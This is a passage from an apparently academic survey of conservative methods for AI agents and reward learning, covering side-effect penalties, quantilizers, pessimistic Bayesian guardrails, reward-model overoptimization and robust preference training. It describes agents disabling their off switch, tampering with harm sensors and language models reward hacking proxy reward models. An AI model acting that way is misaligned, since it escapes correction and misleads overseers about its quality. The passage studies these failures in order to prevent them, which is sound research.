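where R is the written reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the best return the agent could still get on auxiliary goal *i*. Suppose it could get 10, 8 and 6 on three such goals after doing nothing, and 10, 2 and 4 after breaking the vase. The changes add up to 8, and dividing by 24 gives a third. With λ = 0.67, the agent breaks the vase only if that earns at least 0.22 more than doing nothing.

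The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues drew 30 at random for each trial by default, and even five were enough. They explain that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that can still pursue random goals can therefore probably still pursue the right one, which the designers can supply once they notice their mistake.

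This protects people from lasting damage but does little about temporary harm. If the vacuum cleaner frightens the dog every afternoon but the dog calms down by evening, the agent's options are much the same as before.

Turner and colleagues tested several versions on five small grids. An agent passed if it avoided pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a vase back in danger after rescuing it, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

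| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalizing decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
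| AUP, looking one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

AUP penalizes increases as well as decreases in an agent's ability to attain goals, so that the penalty covers disabling the off switch. An agent can pursue nearly any goal better when it is running than when it is off, so disabling the switch increases this ability, and a penalty on decreases alone would miss it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing increases can also hinder changes that people would welcome.

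Looking one step ahead fails because the effect is delayed. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996, the agent can attain 250 by disabling the switch now. If it does nothing for one step, it can still attain 249 by disabling the switch on the next, so the difference is only 1. Full AUP compares what the agent could attain after several more steps of doing nothing, by which time it would have been shut down unless it had disabled the switch.

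### Three versions of doing nothing

The failures in the last two columns of the table come mostly from the choice of default. Using the starting state, the obvious default, can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can never return to a state in which the dish is full, so it is penalized. It avoids the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. With this default, relative reachability and AUP both scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

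Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted solves this, since the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase is a departure from the default, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. So it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. The standard, discounted form of relative reachability scored 0 here, compared with 0.98 with no penalty.

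Stepwise inaction compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to put it back. This default avoided both kinds of bad behavior in the tests. It fails when doing nothing for a moment is disastrous. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, skipping any action leads to a crash, and as Krakovna and colleagues observe, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but whoever writes it has to know that the task is driving.

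### How strong should the penalty be?

Krakovna and colleagues chose β for each grid by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best under the designer's true preferences. This is fine for comparing penalties, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't compute that score. If λ is too large, the agent becomes useless. When λ was above 1, Turner and colleagues' agent never went to its goal, because ending the episode put every auxiliary goal out of reach at once.

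Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works. They adapt AUP to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with any set of scores, such as ratings from smaller models, and penalizing the total difference between an action's scores and the default's. After each action, someone or something reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the system updates

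λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the failure rate the designers will tolerate and η is the step size. With α = 0.05, one complete failure raises λ by 0.95η and each success lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 successes to undo a failure. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run failure rate is at most α, even if an adversary picks the situations. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games that records ethical violations, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward, and the violation rates came close to the targets.

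They also prove that a large enough λ always sends the agent back to the default, so the guarantee holds only if the default is safe. The guarantee also requires the reported loss to be correct, which is a strong assumption when values are unknown. Limiting the long-run failure rate also doesn't help much if one of the permitted failures is irreversible.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution B over actions, such as the ways a careful person might clear a garage. It ranks the actions by the written reward, keeps the best ones until their combined probability under B is *q*, and draws one of these in proportion to B. An action that it keeps therefore has probability B(a)/*q*, and the rest have probability zero. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts.)

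Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The designers don't need to know what it is. Writing P(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, we have P(a) ≤ B(a)/*q* for every action, so

expected cost = Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/*q*) c(a) = (1/*q*) × expected cost under B.

With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways to clear the garage, and one of them destroys something worth $5,000, so the trusted distribution has an expected cost of $5. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 ways that free the most space. If the disastrous way is among them, it has a 1% chance of being picked, and the expected cost is $50. If the disastrous way frees the most space of all, an agent that maximizes the written reward will pick it and lose the full $5,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 would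 do the same, because it picks from only the top one of the 1,000 ways.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. We can trust the heap without trusting any particular apple. But the method fails if the rotten apples look best and there are enough of them to fill the top tenth.

The bound can fail if costs can be negative. If B's harms and benefits average out to zero, ten times that average is still zero, but the quantilizer could draw mostly from the harmful actions. Defining cost as regret under the true reward avoids this, because regret is never negative, but the bound is then useful only if the trusted distribution is very good. The person who chose a 73% of the time had an expected regret of 0.27. Ten times that is 2.7, in a problem where no choice can have a regret above 1. The bound is therefore useful for disasters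 that trusted people almost never cause, but it does little to limit everyday mistakes.

The quantilizer's safety guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a person takes each of them 1% of the time. The person causes the disaster once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could take each action 10% of the time and cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, a thousand times as often. Quantilizing over whole plans limits the increase to a factor of ten, but designers then need a trusted distribution over plans.

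Nobody has settled how to choose *q* or where B should come from. Everitt and colleagues also studied agents that quantilize under a corrupted reward, but they left open how such an agent could set its own threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting optimization in this general way would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. Language model training nevertheless uses a related limit, a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

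### Pessimism with a mentor

A quantilizer can still bring about something that no trusted person has ever done, as long as B gives it some probability. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that probably never would. It keeps a probability for each of many world-models, which predict both what it will observe and what reward it will get. At each step it takes the most probable models until their total exceeds β, and follows the policy

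max over π of min over these models of V(π).

Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. The machine can bleach a stained rug, which is worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 under the respective models, or leave it alone, which is worth 0.3 under all of them. If β is 0.9, the first three models are enough, because their probabilities total 95%. The worst value of bleaching under those three is 0.7, so the machine bleaches the rug. If β is 0.96, the fourth model counts too, the worst value drops to 0, and the machine leaves the rug alone.

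An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve under them. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero over time, while the agent's policy comes to do at least as well as the mentor's.

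Their safety theorem concerns any event E that hasn't happened yet. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. To see what c is, imagine a twin of the true model that agrees with it until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. The prior probability of the twin is c times w.

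The proof relies on the true model and its twin making the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier evidence can change the odds between them. The same fact caused the problem for Armstrong's learner. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or, if there is none, asks the mentor. The rest of the proof shows that the true model's probability is unlikely to fall far below its initial value.

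So the designers never have to define the catastrophe, or even think of it. But β may have to be extremely high. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be one in ten million. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise w in practice. Nearly everything a machine does is also unprecedented under *some* description, such as vacuuming on a rainy Tuesday after two birthdays. The agent avoids paralysis because, under a prior that favors simple models, elaborate events have twins with a tiny c, which fall outside the set. For the same reason, there may be no protection against a catastrophe that takes a long description. The theorem also applies to unprecedented good events exactly as it does to bad ones.

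The theorem assumes that the true world-model is among those the agent considers, and that a program can detect E within certain limits on time and memory. It protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor wouldn't cause it either. The performance results hold only in the limit, and they measure performance by the agent's reward, which may itself be a proxy. Nobody could run the agent as defined except with very simple classes of models.

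Respecting precedent is also a weaker guarantee than behaving like the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time however high β is, although no single choice of heads is unprecedented. This increases the reward, but if the mentor's even mixture mattered for a reason the reward left out, the shift would cause harm that could not be detected by checking each choice separately.

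### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, put the caution in a guardrail separate from the agent. Any system can propose actions, and the guardrail rejects those that might be too likely to cause harm. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote could approve a harmful action if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Deferring to whichever member predicts the most harm is always safe, but it lets any member block an action, however implausible their theory.

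Their compromise is to consult only theories that are plausible enough. A theory qualifies if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any qualifying theory.

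Suppose α is 0.02 and the guardrail rejects anything with more than a 10% risk:

| Probability of theory | Share of total so far | Qualifies? | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | Yes | 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.26 | Yes | 0.2% |
| 4% | 0.04 | Yes | 30% |
| 1% | 0.01 | No | 90% |

The average chance of harm over all four theories is 2.2%, but the guardrail uses 30% and rejects the action. The bound holds with 90% probability if the true theory's prior was above 0.2.

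Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data from a fixed source. With enough data, the true theory dominates, and a single cautious theory is enough to bound the risk. But the result requires every theory to predict different data, and some reward functions predict the same behavior. The guardrail may therefore be unable to rule out a theory under which a harmless action is terrible, even with more data on behavior.

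They discuss one such pair, in which one theory's harm variable records that harm has occurred and the other's records that a sensor has *reported* harm. The two theories agree as long as the sensor works. If α is small enough, both are likely to stay in the set. A system can then avoid tampering with the sensor without having seen anyone do it, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

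Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. The agent plays up to 25 times and starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about what the arms pay. A bound that holds with 95% probability would need α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely explored and earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over the theories. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per play, since 25 plays at that risk add up to a 93% chance of exploding.

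The result limits how far the guardrail can underestimate harm, but not how far it can overestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues list overestimation first among the open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help. They also warn that an agent could learn to exploit errors in a neural network that estimates the risk.

### What makes a default safe?

All of these methods inherit the faults of the default they start from. A limit of ten times the cost of a trusted distribution is reassuring only if the trusted cost is small, which depends on the unknown true reward. If a reward function and its negative both remain possible, neither inaction nor imitation can do well under both. Calling a default safe therefore requires an assumption about people.

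Using inaction as the default assumes that people have arranged things to go well without the agent. Turner and colleagues note that each version of inaction makes this assumption differently. Using the starting state assumes that the world was in good order when the agent arrived. Comparing with never acting assumes that the processes already under way, such as the sushi belt, were set up well. Stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent has done. There is some evidence for such assumptions, and both Turner's group and Krakovna's cite work by Shah and others (2019) that treats the starting state as information about preferences. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been careful to walk around it.

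But the assumption that doing nothing is safe can stop being true as people come to rely on a useful agent. If a milk-buying machine does nothing in its first week, the household is barely affected, since somebody else will go to the shop. After a year, nobody else is checking the fridge, so the household runs out of milk if the machine does nothing.

Imitation, like the cap on regret that ruled out reversed values, assumes that people are competent. It also assumes that the agent is in the person's position. Someone who has cleared garages for years may throw out a box after one glance because they remember packing it. A machine that copies this behavior doesn't have that memory. Asking a mentor avoids this problem because the mentor makes the choice. But Cohen and Hutter mention a related problem, which is that a mentor we trust not to wander into a disaster may still fail to recognize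 the steps that lead to one.

Overman and Bayati suggest other defaults, including the action with the least harm on some known measure and the action on which the overseers' scores vary least. The first leaves the same uncertainty about human values in the choice of measure. The second is safe only if the overseers don't share a blind spot.

Designers can also write down how a model should behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, is meant to keep the company's own models under human control. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide model development from 2027. Such a code could state a default, for example that a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules. Failing usually does little harm before a task has begun. The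 default is harder to interpret partway through a task, as when a machine has emptied a freezer to defrost it and then finds that a rule forbids the next step. If the machine stops there, the food spoils, but putting the food back is another action that needs permission.

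## Pessimistic reward learning in language models

Besides writing rules, developers teach a language model what people want by collecting judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses with high scores. The reward model has to score anything the language model might write, but people have compared only a tiny share of the possible responses.

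### What the comparisons leave open

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the earlier formula for noisy comparisons of trajectories. If r(x,y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁))).

A response that scores one point higher is chosen 73% of the time. Developers train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

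The formula uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt therefore changes no prediction, and it is harmless because the best response stays the same. This is potential shaping in a task with a single step. Missing comparisons are a more serious problem. Suppose someone asks the household machine how to get wine out of a rug. The data include comparisons between a short answer and a detailed one, but nobody has judged an answer that praises the owner's taste at length and then recommends bleach. A reward model that assigns this answer −3 fits the comparisons as well as one that assigns it +3.

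*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) shows the effect of this freedom. Optimizing responses for one reward model did not improve their scores from a second reward model trained on the same data.

### How optimization finds the errors

A language model trained to maximize a reward model's scores drifts toward responses that the reward model overrates. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled the comparisons, a smaller proxy was trained on those labels, and the gold model then evaluated the trained language model. On the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaFarm, a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat the reference answers 37.8% of the time before reinforcement learning and 26.9% afterwards. In a summarization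 task, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score collapsed. By then the proxy was barely better than chance at judging the language model's outputs.

This design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They measured how far training had moved the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the new model gives every response the same probability as the original and grows as the two come apart. If *d* is its square root, the gold score followed

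*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-n sampling, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score of the chosen response peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the fall in gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

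Some of the proxy's errors must get worse as the search selects for higher proxy scores, because random noise alone would not make the true score fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for higher proxy scores would still raise the true score, only more slowly than the proxy score.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, treating β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward for response y to prompt x, where π is the model in training and π_ref is the original model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that such methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning.

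### The lowest value in a confidence set

Suppose the detailed answer beat the short one in 730 of 1,000 comparisons, and the bleach answer beat the short one in their only comparison. The best-fitting scores put the detailed answer one point above the short one and the bleach answer as far above the short one as the model allows. A machine that picks the highest-scoring answer would therefore recommend bleach. Even if the bleach answer is actually one point worse than the short one, it would win a single comparison 27% of the time. No number of further comparisons between the other two answers would correct the mistake.

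*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proposes a pessimistic rule that judges each answer by its lowest plausible reward given the data. Under this rule, the machine gives the detailed answer, whose lowest plausible reward is about 0.9 points above the short answer. The bleach answer's lowest plausible reward is about 2.9 points below the short answer, since an answer that bad would still beat the short one in one comparison out of twenty.

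In general, Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is θ·φ(x,y), where φ lists known features of a response and θ their unknown weights. The method then has three steps:

1. Find the best-fitting weights θ̂.
2. Form a confidence set of all weights close enough to θ̂. The set is narrow in directions where the compared responses differed a lot and wide where they hardly differed.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest value over the set is highest.

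The lowest value has a closed form:

θ̂·(φ_π − v) − *f* · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖.

φ_π is the policy's average features, *f* is the radius of the set, Σ records how much the compared responses differed in each direction, and λ is a small constant. The first term is the estimated reward, and the second is a penalty for features that the comparisons cover poorly.

The vector v is a reference point, like the one that inverse reward design needed. If all the answers about the rug are in English, we can't learn from comparing them how much being in English is worth. Without v, this uncertainty would count against every answer and could make the penalty arbitrarily large. Subtracting v, the features of a typical answer, cancels the features that all the answers share.

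With *m* features and *n* comparisons, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy falls short of the best one by at most

*C* · √((*m* + log(1/δ))/*n* + λ) · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖,

where φ* is the best policy's average features and *C* depends on the size of the rewards and features. They also construct a problem with four possible responses in which the best-fitting scores lead to an average loss of at least 0.1 however much data there is, while the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

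The last factor in the bound is the coverage condition. It is small if people compared responses that differ in the ways that matter for the best policy, and very large if they never did. If the best answer is a kind nobody has judged, the rule avoids it, as the robot avoided the pot of gold. The bound also holds when the machine is compared with any other policy instead of the best one, so the machine does nearly as well as the best policy the comparisons cover.

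This confidence set accounts for sampling error and missing coverage if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the features are adequate. Suppose people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 70% of the time. A million comparisons would shrink the set around a reward function that favors confident mistakes and exclude the true one.

### Staying close to the original model

Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not run directly on a neural network, and that a common penalty in RLHF serves a similar purpose. Developers maximize

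expected score − β · (KL divergence from the reference model),

where the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(x,y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the reference model recommends bleach 1% of the time, and the reward model gives every answer the same score except that one, which it overrates by 5 points. Training raises the bleach answer's share to 60% with β = 1, but only to 2.7% with β = 5. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β. A quantilizer has a fixed limit on how much more likely any action can become, but in this kind of training the limit depends on the reward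 model's score, which may be wrong.

The penalty protects against errors on responses that the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model recommended bleach half the time, the same error would raise the share to 73% even with β = 5. KL divergence also measures only how far the probabilities moved, and Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially.

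In their experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Ono and colleagues found that the gold score collapsed under a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), with or without their own method, described next.

### Doubting one response at a time

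Planning for a single worst case across the whole policy can fail to distinguish reliable reward scores from unreliable ones. Ono and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty is about the weights in the reward model's last layer, planning for one worst set of weights adds the same correction for every response. Their method, SignCert-PO, instead calculates for each response how wrong the reward model would have to be to change the direction of training.

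The language model writes several responses to a prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Let A be a response's score minus the average, and let *h* be the distance between its features in the last layer and the group's average features. The smallest change in the last layer's weights that would reverse the sign of A has length

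Δ = |A| / *h*.

The method multiplies each response's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. For example, when ε = 0.1 and *h* = 2, a response with A = 0.6 has Δ = 0.3 and keeps two thirds of its effect. A response with A = 0.1 has Δ = 0.05, which makes the multiplier −1 and reverses its effect.

These are the shares of responses that the gold model preferred to the reference answers:

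| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Three reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained | 40.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 31.3% |
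| AdvPO, which plans for the worst reward in a confidence region | 47.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO was best in three of these four settings and in the two others that Ono and colleagues tried. Its advantage over ordinary training shrank as the proxy got more preference data, as one would expect of a method that guards against small errors in an estimate. It offers no protection when correcting the score would require a much larger change in the weights. As in the tests of side-effect penalties, the researchers tuned every method using the true score, which here came from the gold model.

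### People who disagree for unrecorded reasons

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one set of values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when choices depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or biases.

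In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and users say whether they prefer answers with or without information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Including the information is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points on average. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers without it.

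If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the comparisons would be the same, but the average would be −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. The usual training instead ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against all the alternatives. Borda count is an old voting rule, known to let voters gain by misreporting their preferences.

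A developer who kept the whole identified set could still choose well here. If points are comparable between students and the low-income students gain between 2 and 20 points, leaving out the information could lead to an average regret of up to 3.2, and including it could lead to up to 0.4, so the minimax-regret choice is to include it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability of preferring a to b is

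Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested the idea on a dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A version that learned distributions and judged each response by its 1st percentile did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2%.

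The spread represents disagreement in the labels, so more data does not remove it. It can show that students disagree about the grant, but not whether the minority gains 2 points or 20. It also cannot show a mistake that all the annotators make.

### Allowing for wrong labels

Distributionally robust optimization assumes that the distribution of the data may be wrong. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes the robust form of DPO as

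min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(θ)],

where θ now stands for the language model's parameters and U is a set of distributions near the observed one. An adversary picks the distribution Q on which the model does worst. Everything depends on which distributions U contains. Earlier methods covered either a shift in the preference data as a whole or noise in the labels, according to *TPO* (2026), which combines separate allowances for changes in the mix of groups, the mix of prompts, and the preferences people have for a given prompt.

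A narrower set leads to less caution. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, trust the prompts and responses and doubt only the labels. If the data suggest that a share *q* of people prefer y₁, their method, DPO-PRO, allows the true share to be anywhere within

*q* ± √(ρ*q*(1 − *q*)),

cut off at 0 and 1, and trains on whichever end is worse for the model. Take ρ = 0.1. If *q* is 0.8, a model that favors y₁ trains as if the share were 0.67, so it favors y₁ less strongly. If *q* is 0.55, the range runs from 0.39 to 0.71. A model that leans either way then trains as if most people leaned the other way, and it ends up indifferent.

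The range doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, because the developers set ρ themselves. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a fuller account of the method, defends this by arguing that more data probably won't resolve the uncertainty in human preferences, because annotators are subjective and inconsistent and change their minds. But the size of ρ is then an assumption that can't be checked against the data, like the caps on a demonstrator's regret.

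Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO with three values of ρ on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data, after flipping some of the labels. A language model judged how often the trained model's responses beat the preferred responses in the data:

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DrDPO, an earlier robust method | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
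| DPO-PRO, range over three values of ρ | 40.3–43.2% | 33.3–35.2% | 28.0–29.0% |

DPO-PRO had a lower win rate than plain DPO until the noise was severe, when its win rate was one or two points higher. The last column tests systematically wrong labels, since flipping 60% of the labels makes a true preference of 90% look like 42%. With ρ = 0.1, the method then allows for values between 26% and 58%. The true value of 90% is far outside this range, so it isn't surprising that DPO-PRO did not recover most of the lost performance.

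The researchers also applied the method to a health program in India run by the nonprofit ARMMAN, simulating how to divide 210 weekly phone calls among 2,100 mothers. A language model wrote reward functions from instructions such as prioritizing "midday calls". After training on noisy labels, the plain DPO model gave the most weight to mothers who wanted calls between 10:30 and 12:30, while the DPO-PRO model counted only those who wanted calls between 12:30 and 3. DPO-PRO's policies scored higher than DPO's on human-written reward functions at every value of ρ. Surprisingly, both methods did better with added noise than without it. The researchers suggest that the original labels were already noisy and that the extra noise kept the models from fitting accidental patterns.

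### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble represents uncertainty with several separately trained reward models instead of a formula. Developers combine the models' scores cautiously. Suppose ten reward models all give a plain answer about the rug 1 point, but eight give the bleach answer 3 points and two give it −2. The third column shows what happens if all ten give the bleach answer 3 points.

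| Way of combining the scores | Bleach answer, two models object | Bleach answer, none object | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Minimum | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean minus the variance | −2.4 | 3 | 1 |

When two models give the other answer a low score, every rule except the mean picks the plain answer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that the cautious score described earlier connects these rules. It approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the score equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With other distributions, subtracting the variance can be too harsh. In the table, for example, it gives −2.4, which is lower than any model's score, while the cautious score with the same β is −1.2. The variance is also hard to estimate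 from a few models, with a typical error of about 71% for an ensemble of five.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies a version of the minimum rule to DPO by taking the lowest implicit reward across several trained models. It first subtracts an average from each model's rewards for a prompt to remove the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

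The danger is that every reward model in an ensemble may give a bad response a high score. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final training on preferences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that if the members' errors average out to zero, training on the ensemble approaches training on the true reward as the ensemble grows, but any bias the members share remains.

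How much a panel adds depends on ρ, now the average correlation between its members' errors. In Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, *J* judges with equally large errors are worth

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. In one of their tests, four real judges were worth about 1.5.

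They also had a small language model write 32 solutions to each of 120 school math problems, and used five judges to pick one. Averaging the judges' scores found a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement found one for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Using all five judges instead of one improved the result by 2.8 percentage points on average. The small model rarely solved a problem, so this test may be weak evidence about stronger ones.

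Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores can never reveal a shared error. Each judge's score is the true quality of a response plus that judge's error. For any function *h* of the response, adding *h* to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores, and therefore the disagreement between judges, unchanged. If every judge gives flattering answers an extra point, flattery may be worth a point or all the judges may be wrong about it. As with R and −R, more of the same evidence cannot separate the two explanations, and a cautious way of combining the scores gives the same result under both.

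To detect an error that all the judges share, developers need a measure of quality from outside the panel. One noisy measure isn't enough to tell how large that error is, because its own noise looks the same as a shared error. Two measures can separate the noise from the shared error if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Math problems have correct answers to check against, but most requests don't. Afrin and Shihab used two further judges as outside measures, and the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one tended to prefer the responses that the other ranked lower.

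## Asking questions to narrow the set

Asking a person is often the quickest way to get evidence that an agent's existing sources can't provide. For example, a panel of judges can't reveal an error that all its members share, and another year of receipts can't show whether someone avoids a food because of its price or an allergy. An agent that can ask doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and acting on a single reward function that may be wrong.

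### What a question is worth

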